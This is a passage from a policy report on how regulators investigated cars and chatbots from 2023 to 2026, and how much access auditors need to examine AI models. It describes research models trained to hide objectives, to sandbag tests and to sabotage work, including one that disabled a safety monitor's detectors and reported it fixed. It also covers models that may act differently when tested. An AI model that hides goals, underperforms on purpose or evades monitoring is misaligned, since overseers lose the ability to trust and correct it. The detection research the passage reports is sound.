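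By December 2025 NHTSA had 80 reports of violations, according to Electrek (2026). On 3 December the agency sent Tesla a request for information, due on 19 January. A week before the deadline Tesla asked for more time, saying that 8,313 records still needed manual review and that its staff could read about 300 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) also records Tesla's complaint that it was answering two other large requests at the same time. The agency granted this extension and three more. The last extended the deadline for some of the answers to 17 April 2026, 135 days after the request, compared with the 47 days NHTSA had first allowed.

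Tesla's explanation is plausible, since a keyword search for traffic violations would return many irrelevant records. But a company that collects driving data from millions of cars could sort such records in advance if it expected regulators to ask for them. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that Tesla and NHTSA had been meeting about the violations. In December 2026, the case still appears to be a preliminary evaluation, six months past its eight-month target.

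### When the update comes before the finding

In September 2021, a month after NHTSA opened its second Autopilot investigation, Tesla sent cars an update that helped them detect emergency lights at night. NHTSA wrote to ask why Tesla had not filed a recall. The agency explained that a manufacturer is still legally required to file one when it uses a remote update to reduce an unreasonable safety risk.

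In practice, the outcome has depended on how much harm the fault did. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after receiving 314 complaints that Teslas braked suddenly on the highway for no visible reason. Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem that February and March. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) asked Tesla to update its answers to questions from more than two years earlier.

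NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, 1,594 days after opening it, and announced the closure in July. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 affected cars out of 695,000, mostly from Tesla's own records. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but NHTSA also noticed that complaints rose and fell with news coverage, and some owners may have stopped reporting. Investigators had found no collisions, which was the stronger reason for closing the case.

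A similar case concerned Smart Summon, which lets owners summon a parked car with their phones. NHTSA opened the investigation on 6 January 2025 and closed it 452 days later, on 3 April 2026 (NHTSA, *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts*, 2026). The agency found 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, but no injuries. Electrek reported that the agency accepted Tesla's six updates as sufficient and did not seek a recall.

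In both cases NHTSA reserved the right to reopen the matter, and its closing document on braking makes clear that it had not found the cars free of defects. A recall would have given owners little more than a letter, but it would have helped the regulator considerably, because the manufacturer must then describe the defect, report on the remedy's progress and face a query if the remedy fails. Without a recall, the regulator has no official finding against which to judge the next version of an updated product. That seems tolerable for faults that cause only minor damage, but it would be a poor rule for serious ones, because a company could escape a finding by releasing updates faster than the regulator could investigate.

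### Cruise, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet under the car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise the next day. The DMV maintains that Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging. It learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

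Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. In January 2024, a law firm it had hired reported that employees had tried to do so, but that a poor internet connection had interfered and nobody had pointed out the dragging. Many Cruise employees already knew about the dragging.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order also omitted the dragging. The company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024, and later that year it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and paid another $500,000. The suspension was far more damaging than these penalties, which were small for a company that had spent billions. Cruise halted its driverless service across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

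NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 16 October 2023, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in early November to change how they behaved after a crash. The recall was unusually fast but still came after the suspension. California did not need to prove a defect, because Cruise needed a permit to operate and the DMV could suspend it at once. NHTSA had no comparable power. The state's order was also narrower than a complete ban, and the FAA overlooked this kind of limited restriction with the 737 MAX.

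The case also shows the limits of short reporting deadlines. NHTSA received Cruise's one-day report on time, but the report was false by omission. Cruise held the decisive evidence, the full video. If NHTSA had been entitled to the raw recording within a day, it would not have had to rely on what Cruise chose to describe.

### Waymo's school buses, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove around a school bus in Atlanta that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing media reports. The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those incidents came in November, after Waymo had described software changes meant to fix the problem.

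The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads near schools during pick-up and drop-off until it could show that the cars obeyed the law. Waymo declined. Neither the district nor NHTSA could force it to comply, and Texas had passed a permit law for driverless cars but had not begun to enforce it. In December, less than two months after NHTSA opened its case, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars through a software update. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

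This was much faster than the Autopilot recall, partly because the rule is simple. A car must stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, so one video can show a violation, and nobody has to decide how attentive a driver should have been. The Austin cameras also gave investigators evidence independent of the company and kept recording after each update. A similar public test would help a chatbot regulator, provided the company could not train its model to pass only that test.

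On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a similar complaint about Tesla, a petition alleging that its driverless taxis speed through school zones. The evidence listed in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) is thin, with four incidents and no crashes. NHTSA has 120 days to decide whether to investigate, and Lambert (2026) puts the deadline at about 21 January 2027 in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*.

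### The Cybercab, September 2026

Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, over a possible breach of federal standards rather than a suspected defect. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet these standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards instead of approving designs in advance. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA asks how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to the Cybercab.

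The standard for brakes, for example, requires a foot control. Tesla maintains that the Cybercab already complies and needs no exemption, which would limit how many it could build (Axios, *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*, 2026). Amazon's Zoox, which also runs cars without steering wheels, sought an exemption and received NHTSA's approval in July (Stan, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, 2026). Tesla's argument has some basis, since the standards assume a human driver. NHTSA is rewriting several of them, including the one on brake pedals, but insists that the existing rules apply until it finishes.

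A week after opening the audit, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests for answers under oath, due on 30 September. An incomplete or untruthful reply could bring penalties of up to $139 million (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It answered, but the public version is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). NHTSA can read the full reply, but passengers and rival companies can't check Tesla's reasoning.

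Tesla kept the service running while NHTSA waited for the answers. If the agency decides that the Cybercab breaks the standards, the usual consequence would be a recall, which Tesla could not carry out by remote update if it had to add a brake pedal.

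## Chatbots under privacy, consumer and online safety law, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator barred OpenAI from using Italians' data and gave it 20 days to explain itself. Unlike Tesla with the Cybercab, OpenAI had to stop before answering questions, because privacy law allows the regulator to restrict a company's use of data before it has finished investigating. American, British and European Union regulators relied on consumer and online safety law instead. Legislators did not write any of these laws mainly for chatbots, so regulators could act on only some parts of a chatbot.

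### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used an emergency procedure to issue a provisional restriction under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The full board ratified it on 8 April. According to IRIS Merlin, a bulletin on European media law, the restriction took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy.

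The Garante's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI, lists the grounds for the restriction, including the lack of a legal basis for training on people's data and false statements by ChatGPT about real people. Another ground was that OpenAI had no age check, although it meant the service for people aged 13 and over, so children might receive answers unsuited to their development. False statements and unsuitable answers are faults in the product as well as possible breaches of privacy law, and citing them was the closest the Garante came to alleging a defect.

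The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set conditions for ChatGPT's return after the restriction. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data and claim a proper legal basis for training. It also had to let people object to that use and ask for corrections, and make Italian users confirm their age. The Garante's *ChatGPT* notice gave the company until 30 April, though the authority allowed more time for a publicity campaign and a real age-verification system.

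OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, 29 days after the restriction. It had added notices, an objection form and an age confirmation button, none of which required changing the model. The fault that most resembled a defect, false statements about people, remained. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not yet correct them and offered to delete the data instead.

The investigation continued until 2 November 2024, 583 days after the restriction, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the main findings were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open with its users. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate.

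The Court of Rome suspended Italy's fine against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the judge found Italy had no jurisdiction over the company, so the ruling did not clear OpenAI.

Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads a cross-border case. This rule spares companies from answering to every national authority, but it also allows a company to change its lead regulator during a case, which may waste years of investigation. OpenAI had no European office in March 2023 and established one in Ireland while the Garante was investigating it.

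### DeepSeek, January 2025

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days of its launch. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* traces the case to a complaint from Altroconsumo, an Italian consumer group. On 28 January 2025 the Garante sent questions to the two companies behind the chatbot and gave them 20 days to answer.

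The companies replied on 30 January, two days after the Garante's request, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called this reply entirely unsatisfactory. The same day, it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened a fuller investigation.

Unlike the ChatGPT restriction, this one was not provisional. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) declares the processing unlawful and warns of criminal and administrative penalties for non-compliance. The Garante could reach this finding in two days because the companies had disputed the law without defending how they handled data.

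OpenAI had a reason to cooperate, since it wanted its Italian users back and could see what it had to do. DeepSeek's reply suggests that it saw less to gain. The order also covered only the companies' own service, not the copies that other people ran using the model weights DeepSeek had published.

### The FTC's questions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It needs a court order to stop a practice before its case is finished. It has therefore mostly asked chatbot companies questions.

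In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency asked how the company trained its models, how it assessed risks before release and what it had done about the March data leak. It also asked about complaints that ChatGPT had made false or harmful statements about people. FTC rules give a company 14 days to meet the agency's staff about such a demand, and 20 days to ask the commissioners to narrow it. More than three years later, no charge or settlement from this inquiry appears to be public.

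On 11 September 2025, the FTC used a different power, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any particular company of breaking the law. Insurance Journal's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reports that the orders went to Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. The FTC wanted to learn how they measured, tested and monitored their chatbots, and what they had done to limit use by children and teenagers.

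The FTC usually allows 45 days for answers to orders of this kind, but takes far longer to report on what it learns. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff published their report in September 2024. No chatbot report appears to be public yet, and on the same timetable one would arrive in mid-2029.

The FTC's questions may still have had some effect. Seven weeks after the orders, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. But families were also suing the company over the deaths of young users, so the decision cannot be credited to the FTC alone.

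### Grok's sexualised images

xAI was thus already facing an American regulator's questions in September 2025. IT-Online, a South African news site that reprinted a European Commission announcement, adds that the Commission sent X its own questions about xAI's chatbot Grok on 19 September, partly because Grok had produced antisemitic posts that summer. X is the social media platform on which Grok replies to users in public. Three months later, people on X discovered that Grok would undress real people in photographs or put them in sexual poses.

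AI Forensics, a research group, studied images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. These percentages do not measure how many images were illegal, because a picture of someone in a swimsuit may be lawful. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

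The European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, both began to act in the first ten days of January. The Commission enforces the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), and Ofcom enforces the UK's Online Safety Act.

| | European Commission | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 8 January: orders X to keep its Grok documents | 5 January: asks X for an explanation |
| Formal case | 26 January | 12 January |
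| Main issue | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Whether X assessed the risk of illegal content and protected UK users from it |
| Power before a final decision | Can order interim measures itself | Must apply to a court |
| Largest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Status in early December 2026 | No decision | Open, with no provisional finding |

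On 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its case and before either regulator had made any findings, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept investigating, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that, after the restrictions, Grok still produced sexualised images when users explicitly said that the people in them had not consented.

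### What Ofcom could reach

Ofcom sent X legally binding information requests in the week after it opened the case. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* describes how its researchers examined X and Grok directly in February and March, using accounts Ofcom controlled. This gave Ofcom evidence that did not depend on X, but only of what an ordinary user could see.

Ofcom had much less power over xAI. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. If Grok posts an illegal image on X, other users can see it, so the Act applies. If the standalone Grok app makes the same image for one person without searching the web, Ofcom generally cannot investigate the image's creation. It could consider only whether xAI kept children away from pornography. Britain's privacy regulator, the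 Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining, among other things, how xAI developed Grok and what safeguards it built.

Ofcom narrowed its case on 14 October. It had seen that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom then set aside its questions about child protection duties to concentrate on illegal content. As with Tesla's updates for sudden braking, the remedy came sooner, but the regulator made no finding on the issue.

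If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before reaching a final decision. By 5 December, 327 days after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice.

Ofcom's emergency power is a court order that can make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a service, or internet providers block it. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's group director for online safety, explained in *Online Safety Act*, an October letter to a House of Lords committee, why even an interim order is slow. Ofcom must show that the company is probably breaking the law, which takes about as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths suggested lowering the standard to grounds for suspicion. He also raised the possibility of a new power for Ofcom to require urgent action itself, with safeguards.

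A lower standard could be dangerous if the only remedy were to block X, because a mistaken order would silence millions of lawful users. Ofcom warned in February about the effect on freedom of expression. A mistaken order to switch off Grok's photo editing would do much less harm, since it would be a limited restriction, like California's order to Cruise. xAI took a similar step voluntarily in January, so an order might have added little at the time, but it would have stopped the company from reversing the change.

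Fines are a weak threat against some of the companies Ofcom regulates. Griffiths reported that Ofcom had issued 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, and that two providers had paid £135,000. Most of the fined providers were small companies based abroad, and Ofcom expects larger ones to pay. Ofcom's power to demand information looks stronger. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that a court rejected the three companies' argument that Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation were too burdensome.

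### The Commission's case

The Commission also acted on Grok only through X. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* notes that the Commission had no direct means of acting against an AI system in January, because the EU's AI Act was not yet fully in force. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to send the Commission a special assessment before launching a feature that critically changes those risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) names both duties as subjects of the investigation.

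A missing assessment should be easier to prove than a defect, since the Commission can see whether X sent one. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok even if X claims it is a separate product from another company, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it.

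The Grok case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. Other DSA cases have taken longer. The European Commission opened an earlier investigation of X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. On the day Vergnolle's article appeared, the Commission announced provisional findings about scam advertisements in a case against Meta that dates from April 2024 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At the pace of the first X case, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028.

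The Commission did take the useful step of protecting evidence 18 days before it opened the formal case, by extending an order it had already sent to X. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports that X must keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. The order will expire long before a decision on that timetable unless the Commission extends it again.

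### Legal breaches and defects

The Garante acted quickly partly because it needed no court's permission and partly because it could see the breaches from outside. Anyone could see whether ChatGPT had an age check or a notice about training data. It was just as easy to confirm that OpenAI had added them, so the authority could lift the restriction within a month. The Commission can also order interim measures, but it does not appear to have done so against Grok. X had already restricted the feature, which weakened the case for urgency.

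The European and British laws would have done little about the asthma advice in the ChatGPT Health study. The Garante could have examined how OpenAI handled patients' data, but the advice could be dangerous even if every notice and consent form was in order. Ofcom has no general power over a private conversation with a chatbot, and bad medical advice is not usually illegal content. Under the DSA, the Commission can consider harm to physical and mental health, but mainly when judging how a large platform or search engine managed the risk.

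American consumer law comes closest to a test for defects. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Patients can seldom spot wrong medical advice, so a dispute over a chatbot's advice would depend on how many people it harmed and how many it helped. The FTC could demand OpenAI's logs to find out, but it would need a court order to stop the advice in the meantime.

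## How much access an investigator needs: experiments, 2024 to 2026

When Ofcom examined Grok in early 2026, its researchers could record the images Grok produced but could not find out why it produced them. Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure how much more investigators learn when a company gives them more access. Their usual method is an auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team, or another AI system, tries to find it.

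### Seven kinds of access

| Access | What the investigator gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safety plans, internal test reports, release decisions, incident reports | What did the company know, and did it follow its own rules? |
| API prompts | The model's answers to any input, in large numbers | Does the fault occur, and on which prompts? |
| API with reasoning traces and without safety filters | The intermediate steps the model writes before answering, and a version with the filters off | Is the fault in the model or in a filter? Is the model unable to do something, or refusing? |
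| Fine-tuning | The right to train a copy of the model further on chosen examples | Does the model have an ability that it isn't showing? |
| Weights and internal activations | The model's numbers, and the signals they produce as it works | What happens inside the model when the fault occurs? |
| Training data and logs | The material the model learned from, and records of its use | Where did the fault come from, and how many users met it? |
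| Interviews with staff | The people who built, tested and approved the model | Why did they release it, and which records matter? |

Researchers call prompting black-box access and a full view of the model's internals white-box access, with various shades of grey between them.

Deeper access is not always more useful. In the ChatGPT Health case, testing a version without filters might reveal why the crisis-line banner disappeared, but even access to the weights would not reveal how many real patients got bad advice.

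Access to a company's staff matters because an investigator with every document may not know which ones to read. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". The FDA had the same problem with Tavneos and got the full account only once it knew what to ask.

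### The argument against prompting alone

In January 2024 outside testers of the leading commercial models could do little more than send prompts. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a proper audit requires more access than this. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they will probably miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. They can't test the model separately from its filters. Their results depend on which questions they choose, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

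One of their examples is a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor can look for cases of this by prompting the model. An auditor who can see the model's activations, its internal signals, could also train a simple classifier to read the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably has nothing to adapt to. That is stronger evidence that the model doesn't flatter users this way than a set of neutral answers, but it isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

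*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should accept. It points out that answers to prompts accurately reflect how a system behaves in practice, and prompting carries less risk of leaks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, but neither establishes when deeper access is worth its risks, which only experiments can settle.

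### A model with a hidden objective

In the best-known auditing game, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. They first taught it about the biases with artificial documents, which described about 50 of them. The documents claimed, for instance, that reward models favour answers that recommend a film or encourage the user to vote.

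Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Marks and colleagues also got the model to reveal information about the biases by having it write as someone other than the assistant. It did so in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4% when it continued a passage describing the assistant from the outside.

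Both methods failed almost completely on a close copy of the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made the copy by repeating the training on Llama, a model whose weights anyone can download. The copy rarely confessed under automated questioning, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Examining its internals was more promising, since one feature became active whenever the model exploited a bias. The researchers did not run an auditing game, so they can't tell whether that clue would have led a team to the answer.

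Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 Anthropic project, therefore gave the original game to an AI agent that could question the model, study its internals and search its training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the internals and searching the training data were key to finding the objective.

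The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so the 42% figure may overstate its success. The search tool also had an unusual advantage, because the training data contained documents describing the behaviour the agent was looking for. Someone investigating a real chatbot's bad asthma advice might find nothing so explicit in its training data.

### Accusing harmless models

Marks's game included no harmless models, so auditors could not falsely accuse one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder game that did include them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes its five models. The researchers had trained two of them to sandbag, meaning to do worse on some tests than they could. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

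A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to prompt the five models, read their answers and examine their internal signals. They judged one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. They then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team's final score was still only two out of five, the same as if they had accused every model.

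This is a serious warning for regulators, who might have restricted three sound products on that evidence. It probably overstates the difficulty of ordinary cases, because the other team deliberately built its models to fool the investigators, which few companies will do. Fine-tuning worked better as a remedy than as a detector, since it removed the sandbagging from every model that had it.

### Which tools help most

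In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

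With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool, a form of prompting, raised that to 58.0%. A second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text, without the usual conversation format. Tools for inspecting the target model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models but slightly lowered success on some harder ones. For the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

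This result, which Casper and colleagues would not have predicted, is weaker evidence against them than it appears, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, and often used its tools badly. It never tried the simple version of plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the attempts where that tool was available. The results therefore reflect the investigator's skill as well as its access. The prompting tools also required more access than an ordinary chatbot gives, because they let the agent drop the chat format or write the first words of the model's answer. A regulator with only an account on the public app would have less access than the weakest useful toolkit in this experiment provided.

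The ten guesses matter too. They suit research, but a regulator has to name one fault and defend it.

Human review of the evidence can make up for much of an automated auditor's weakness. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, made its detectors return nothing and reported the service fixed. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who reviewed the results correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs within two hours.

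The automated auditor's report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The files contained damning conversations with the other two, but the averages and overall summary obscured them. The test was easy because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and the human auditor was an expert who audits Anthropic's real releases. Even so, an investigator should ask for the conversations behind a company's test report as well as the report.

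### Models that recognise a test

Testing relies on a model responding to testers as it does to everyone else. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100 real conversations. An investigator who runs 300 realistic tests has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. But if the model can tell tests from real use and is more careful in tests, 300 safe answers reveal little about how it responds to users. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the model has learned to be cautious with questions that sound like an examiner's.

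Krywko reports some evidence that models respond differently depending on who appears to be asking. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the person asking. When that person appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so reading the reasoning traces may not expose the problem.

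One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the system prompts, tools and code from real deployments. Its test conversations then won 32.8% of realism comparisons with real ones, up from 4.6%. The rate at which the models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the less realistic tests. Only the provider has most of these materials, so an investigator who requests them first can run better tests.

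Investigators can also rely less on tests. Logs record what the model did when nobody was examining it. Internal signals may differ when the answers look normal, but in Taylor's game a detector that correctly flagged one sandbagger also gave false alarms when harmless models showed their odd habits. Chiodo argues for sampling the model when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reading random conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. That is a strong objection to relying on logs before a release, but a weaker one once a regulator suspects a particular defect, because the investigator then knows what to search for.

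### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditors had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the most advanced AI developers. The paper accompanied the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Higher levels take longer, cost more and rely less on the company's own statements.

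| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with reasoning traces and optional filters; some internal information | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; interviews across departments | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
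| AAL-3, high | Several years | All internals and training data; continuous monitoring; any relevant employee | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 for the leading developers soon. They thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 and the top two levels might be feasible in 2027 if investment began quickly. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) compares the lowest level to the outside tests AI companies already allow.

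Those tests have often been short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, although the European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Each member of Taylor's team also spent roughly a week on the first round. With so little time, evaluators rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. But a longer test can delay a release, and the developer may change the model before testing ends.

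Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to the size of the change in a model, with prompting for a minor update and full access to the model's internals for a large gain in ability. A defect investigator should instead match access to the suspected fault. For example, to count the asthma patients whom ChatGPT told to wait, a regulator would need a limited set of users' conversations. The two lower levels of the AVERI scheme don't list access to such conversations.

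The scheme does help with products that keep changing. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they tested is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, such as when the provider replaces the model. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion. A regulator could adopt the same rule, which would deter refusal more than a daily fine does.

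If a regulator opened 38 cases a year, as NHTSA did in the year to March 2026, and paid for an AAL-2 audit in each, it would spend at least $38 million. Companies could pay instead, but auditors who depend on them for fees have a reason to be lenient. In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

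### What companies fear, and the answers

The most serious objection is that someone could steal the weights and run the model without the provider's safeguards. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can study the internals without holding a copy, by running their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company could also give auditors a mock model for developing tests, then run the finished tests on the real one. Neither arrangement is foolproof, since some internal values would let an outsider reconstruct the weights. Someone therefore has to rule on disputed requests, which takes time.

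Trade secrets are harder to protect. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out details of its size and design. An evaluator with several clients may carry know-how between them. Versions of a model without safety training could also help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. Companies can limit these risks by requiring non-disclosure agreements, using accounts that expire and showing evaluators only the parts they need.

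For the most sensitive material, auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear sites. On-site work is slow and expensive, and the company must spare staff to supervise it. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because AI companies constantly recruit each other's researchers. That is a fair point, but they concede that, without a law to back its rules, a company may find them harder to enforce on auditors than on its own staff.

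A newer idea is the secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an evaluator can test a model while each side keeps its material hidden from the other. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried this only on small systems that were not in public use. Enclaves also required everyone involved to be online at once. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a workshop in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed this and related methods.

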